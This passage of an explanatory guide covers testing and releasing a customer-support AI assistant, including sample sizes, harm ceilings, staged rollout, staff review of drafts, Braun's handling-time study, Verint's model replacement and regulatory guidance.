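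The size of the test affects which assistants pass. With the shop's 400 cases, the accuracy estimate has a margin of about 3 points, so an assistant has to score about 93% to meet a floor of 90%. An assistant whose true accuracy is 93.5% would fail roughly 40% of the time. If that seems too harsh, the shop should use more cases rather than lower the floor after a failure.

The conditions for release should depend on how the assistant will be used. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable where a person checks its work but inadequate where nobody does.

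### A one-page report

The shop's results below are invented for illustration. The page also lists the proposed use, the grader, and the versions of the model, prompt, help pages and policy.

| Measure | Condition for direct replies | Result | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | Lower end at least 90% | 93.5% (90.4% to 96.6%) | Yes |
| Harmful drafts | Upper end at most 0.5% | 45 confirmed in 10,000; upper end about 0.9% | No |
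| Cases where three drafts agree | Lower end at least 90% | 380 of 400, or 95% (92.4% to 96.7%) | Yes |
| Abstentions on answerable questions | 2% to 10% | 4% | Yes |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | Lower end at least 80% | 48 of 50, or 96% (86.5% to 98.9%) | Yes |

The 45 harmful drafts found in 10,000 are 0.45%, which is under the ceiling, but the grader may have missed up to 27 more. Reading more of the unflagged drafts wouldn't change the result. Even if the grader had missed none, the upper end of the estimated rate for future messages would be about 0.6%, which is above the ceiling. Either the assistant has to improve or the shop has to give it a smaller job.

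A breakdown by topic shows which job might suit it.

| Topic | Messages | Confirmed harmful drafts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status and delivery | 7,000 | 3 | 0.04% |
| Ordinary returns | 2,400 | 8 | 0.33% |
| Returns of software | 500 | 19 | 3.8% |
| Refund to a different card | 100 | 15 | 15% |

Three quarters of the confirmed harm comes from 6% of the messages. The shop decides not to let the assistant reply directly to customers for now. Staff will see drafts on the first three topics once the shop has measured how many bad drafts staff stop. Requests for a different card will go to staff with no draft, because drafts on that topic are well written but harmful 15% of the time, and the risk of misleading staff outweighs their usefulness.

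Order status looks safe enough for direct replies, but the shop picked that topic after seeing the results, and luck probably helped a little in giving it the fewest failures. The shop therefore needs to test it again on new messages. Suppose the shop sets a ceiling of 0.2% for this topic, or 14 harmful replies a month. By the rule of three, a test of 1,500 drafts with no harmful ones would meet that ceiling. But if the true rate is 3 in 7,000, the assistant would pass that test only 53% of the time. A test of 3,900 drafts that allows up to three harmful ones gives the same protection, and the assistant would pass it 91% of the time. The shop has to choose between the two tests before it starts.

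### Comparing the assistant with staff

The shop should compare the assistant's harm rate with that of its own staff, because a rate of 0.5% may sound high but be no worse than theirs. For a fair comparison, staff and the assistant should answer the same cases with the same account data and rules. The shop then removes signatures and formatting, mixes the replies, and gives them to human graders who don't know who wrote each one. Past staff replies are a poorer comparison, since staff may have phoned a colleague or the warehouse before answering. Reference answers copied from old staff replies would also favour staff.

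Harmful replies are so rare that comparing their rates requires a large sample. The planning formula used earlier for comparing two versions gives about 6,800 replies from each side for an 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 0.9% from one of 0.5%. Most shops can't collect and grade that many, but a few hundred replies are enough to compare accuracy roughly and to show whether the staff themselves would meet the accuracy floor.

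An assistant can be riskier than staff even if its error rate is the same. Ten employees who each misremember a different rule will give ten different wrong answers, and a colleague may overhear one of them. An assistant that misreads one rule may give every customer the same wrong answer overnight. Matching the staff's error rate is also no legal defence, since the CMA holds the business responsible for what both the staff and the assistant tell customers. If staff often get a rule wrong, that is a reason to retrain them.

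### Releasing in stages

Even a good offline result leaves some questions open. GitHub's system cut false alarms by 95% in an offline test without missing too many passwords. GitHub took this as enough reason to run a live experiment, but not as proof of how the system would behave. The shop could go through four stages.

| Stage | What the shop learns | What it needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|
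| Offline tests | Accuracy, harm, consistency and abstentions | Every condition for the next use met |
| Drafts shown to staff | How many bad drafts staff stop, and whether drafts save time | A separate test passed for the topic that will get direct replies |
| Direct replies on order status, at first for one customer in ten | Complaints, repeat messages and harm in real traffic | Two months below the harm ceiling |
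| More topics, one at a time | Whether each new topic does as well | The same conditions for each topic |

Starting with one customer in ten limits the damage. If the harm rate on order status is 0.2%, the shop would send one or two harmful replies in the first month instead of 14. Choosing those customers at random also lets the shop compare them with the rest of its customers over the same weeks.

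The shop should also set a rule for returning to checked drafts. Suppose people read 500 random direct replies a month, and the shop goes back to checked drafts if four or more are harmful. At the permitted rate of 0.2%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 1%, the shop would have a 73% chance of catching it in the first month. That is too slow for severe harm, so a single leaked address or refund to a stranger's card should stop direct replies the same day. The CMA says speed matters most when an agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers.

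### Braun's study of handling time

A system can do well in offline tests and still save staff no noticeable time. *Solving the Task but Not the Problem* (Braun, 2026) describes a company that brokers household energy contracts and received up to 1,200 support emails a day. The company's new email program sorted messages by topic and urgency, looked up the customer's contract, and suggested a standard reply.

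In the study, staff spent eight weeks getting used to the new program, then worked for ten days without the language features, ten days with them, and ten days without them again.

| | Without features | With features | Without features again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails opened per day | 486 | 546 | 677 |
| Average handling time | 3 min 19 s | 2 min 39 s | 2 min 25 s |

Braun found no clear evidence that the features affected handling time. Staff got even faster after the company switched the features off, and they tended to work faster when more emails were waiting. If the study had ended after the third phase, the company could have credited the features with a 20% saving in handling time.

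The features may still have saved time. A straight line through the results of the two phases without the features predicts that staff would take about 3 minutes 2 seconds at the third phase's workload, 23 seconds more than they actually took. Two points are far too few to trust such a line, and practice with the program may also have made staff faster. A group working without the features at the same time would have separated these explanations, but the study didn't have one.

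Sorting by urgency cut the average wait for a first reply to urgent emails from 293 minutes to 260, but raised it for low-priority emails from 300 minutes to 491. The 19 employees were lukewarm about the suggested replies. When asked whether they generally trusted the replies, their average agreement was 0 on a scale from −2 to 2.

Braun gives the offline accuracy as 0.90 for topics and 0.85 for urgency, but these figures overstate how well the system labelled emails. They combine separate scores for each label, and each score counts emails correctly given a different label as successes. The precision and recall in the same tables show that the system gave 75% of emails the right topic and 79% the right urgency. The system could also help only to a limited extent, since 57% of the test emails belonged to no particular topic and 54% of replies used no standard text.

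The system was simple. It gave each word a weight according to how often it appeared in the email and how rare it was in others, then used a basic classifier to choose a label. It wrote nothing itself. An assistant that drafts whole replies could save much more time, but it also gives staff more to read. If writing a reply takes *w* minutes, checking a draft takes *v*, and staff have to rewrite a share *r* of drafts from scratch, drafts save time only if

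*r* < 1 − *v*/*w*.

If writing a reply takes three minutes and checking a draft takes one, the shop saves time as long as staff rewrite fewer than two thirds of the drafts. If a proper check against the rules and the order takes two and a half minutes, the limit drops to one sixth. The shop therefore can't use accuracy alone to predict how much time it will save.

The shop can measure the time saved better than Braun could if it shows drafts for a random half of each employee's messages, because busy weeks and fast workers then affect both halves equally. If handling times have a standard deviation of three minutes, the shop needs about 1,300 messages in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-second saving.

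### What staff edits measure

When staff start to use the drafts, the shop gets a record of every change they make without extra work. But staff also reword correct drafts to suit their own style and leave errors they don't notice, so the share of unedited drafts is not a reliable measure of accuracy.

Suppose 6.5% of drafts are wrong. In a quiet week, staff correct 60% of those and reword 10% of the right ones, so they edit 13% of all drafts. In the week before Christmas, they correct 30% of the wrong drafts and reword 5% of the right ones, so they edit only 6.6%. The assistant is no better, but it seems to have improved because the edit rate has halved. Meanwhile, the share of replies that reach customers with an error has risen from 2.6% to 4.6%.

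Braun's figures suggest that something like this happens in practice. Staff confirmed the system's topic label on 9,321 emails and changed it on 1,545, which Braun treats as an accuracy of 86%. In the offline test, the system had chosen the right topic for only 75% of emails. If it was no better in live use, about 2,700 labels were wrong, and staff left at least 1,100 of them (42%) as they were. The same calculation for urgency gives 29%. (Neither percentage appears in the paper.)

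Chance in the offline test can't explain gaps this large, though the live emails may have been easier. Staff may also have seen little reason to fix a label, but would care more about a false promise of a refund. The evidence for over-reliance is therefore only suggestive, but it is strong enough that an edit rate is a poor substitute for marking drafts. Handling time has the same weakness, because staff can shorten it by approving drafts without reading them.

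A direct test is to plant errors. The shop could slip 100 drafts with known faults into the staff's work over several weeks, with software that stops them from reaching customers. Staff should know that this happens but not when. The planted drafts should also be rare, since staff who meet one every hour will read more carefully than usual. If staff stop 80 of the 100, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from 71% to 87%. Combining the lower end with a harm rate of 0.9% gives a cautious estimate of the harm that gets through:

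0.9% × (1 − 0.71) = 0.26%, or 26 replies in 10,000.

Edits are still useful for finding faults. If staff keep deleting the same sentence about restocking fees, the developers should find out where it comes from.

### Testing again after a change

Test results apply only to the version tested. GitHub reran its offline tests after every meaningful change and recorded the prompt, model, test data and settings each time. It changed one major thing at a time, because testing a new prompt and a new model together can hide the effect of each. It also kept old versions ready to restore.

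| What changed | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The model, or the provider's version of it | Run every test again, with some new human marks to check the grader |
| The prompt | Run every test again, since a sentence added for one topic can affect others |
| Help pages | Run the cases that depend on them and a sample of the rest, because a new page can push an old one out of the search results |
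| A policy rule | Correct the reference answers and checks, then run every case the rule affects and a sample of the rest |

The hidden half of the test set becomes less reliable with use, because each time the shop rejects a version for its score on the hidden cases, the developers learn a little about those cases. The shop should replace some of them with recent messages every few months, and run the old version on the new cases too so that the comparison stays fair.

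The release rule must also set in advance how much worse a new version may be. For example, it could require the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy to be above −2 percentage points. This is better than requiring "no significant difference", because a small test will rarely find a significant difference even when the new version is worse.

### Verint's procedure for replacing a model

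Companies that rent a model sometimes have to replace it because the provider is retiring it. This happens to Verint's products about once a year. When Claude 3 Haiku was nearing retirement, Casey and colleagues chose its replacement in six steps.

| Step | What they did | Models dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took only models that had passed checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability | Many, leaving 11 |
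| 2 | Dropped models that couldn't keep to the required output format | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
| 3 | Counted abstentions and compared correctness with the old model | None |
| 4 | Dropped models that abstained much more, were slower, or were less often correct | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Gemma 3 27B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 5 | Checked style and tried to fix faults through the prompt | Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode |
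| 6 | Chose a combination that covered every region and feature | Claude 4.5 Haiku, Nova Pro, Qwen3-235B |

Verint ran the checks that took the least work early, so it didn't have to mark answers from models it could never use. Qwen3-32B also broke the output format at first, but adding examples to the prompt fixed this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct more often than the old model but was slower, taking 1.9 seconds per answer on the internal questions instead of 1.1. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest estimated correctness, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region. Verint chose Qwen3-32B without reasoning as its main model and Nova 2 Lite for work with files.

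The written rule for step 4 removes models with a measurable drop in correctness, and only Nova Micro had one. Casey and colleagues also dropped Nova Lite and Gemma because they couldn't show that either model was better than the old one. On the internal questions, the 90% interval for Gemma's change ran from −4.8 to +6.0 points. Requiring evidence of improvement is stricter than the written rule, and they acknowledge that it may have removed good models because the test sets were so small.

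The procedure has gaps that the shop would need to fill. It used the rate of wrong answers as a stand-in for harm and didn't measure whether repeated questions got the same answer. All the tests were in English, although the product supports several languages.

Casey and colleagues then tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, both by hand and with two automatic tools, Amazon's prompt optimiser and MIPROv2. The changes in correctness below are in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

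| Prompt | Internal set: abstentions | Internal set: change | HotpotQA: abstentions | HotpotQA: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1% | – | 4.0% | – |
| MIPROv2, tuned on word overlap | 7.5% | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | 7.5% | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| MIPROv2, tuned on Verint's grader | 6.4% | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | 6.5% | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |
| Amazon's optimiser | 1.1% | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | 2.5% | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
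| Key instructions in capitals | 7.4% | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | 5.0% | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |

With both MIPROv2 prompts, the assistant made fewer errors on the internal questions by abstaining more, which Verint counts as an improvement. It did no better on HotpotQA, even though MIPROv2 had tuned the prompts on questions from that set. Verint kept its original prompt. With only one test set, it might have adopted a prompt that helped on some questions and created more work on others.

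### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The CMA asks businesses to test an AI agent before deployment and to keep monitoring it once it is in use. A business that buys its agent from a supplier has to check that the supplier has taken the proper steps. Whoever reviews the agent's refund exchanges should have appropriate experience and check that decisions reflect the customer's request, the time limits and the amounts due. The CMA sets no pass mark for accuracy or harm.

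American guidance from the standards agency NIST is voluntary and more technical. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Its intended readers include companies that deploy AI, and NIST warns that automated tests can't meet every need. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced another draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests around their goals and a system's real-world effects. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to add consistency and the severity of failures to the January draft. They compared this with aviation, where a system has to meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target is stricter when a failure would have worse consequences.

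International guidance doesn't give the numbers either. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, doesn't cover how to interpret results.

Financial firms face more specific expectations. In October 2026, Singapore's central bank issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The guidelines take effect in October 2027 and require firms to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, in proportion to their severity. The proposed version listed testing and human oversight among the controls, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). A bank remains accountable for a chatbot that another company built or runs, according to CNA's *Financial institutions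 remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, has chosen not to write new rules for AI. FOW (2026) reported in June that the FCA would publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year and rely on existing rules, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for customers. The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, a scheme with two planned groups of about five to ten firms each, and has promised a report on it after about a year.
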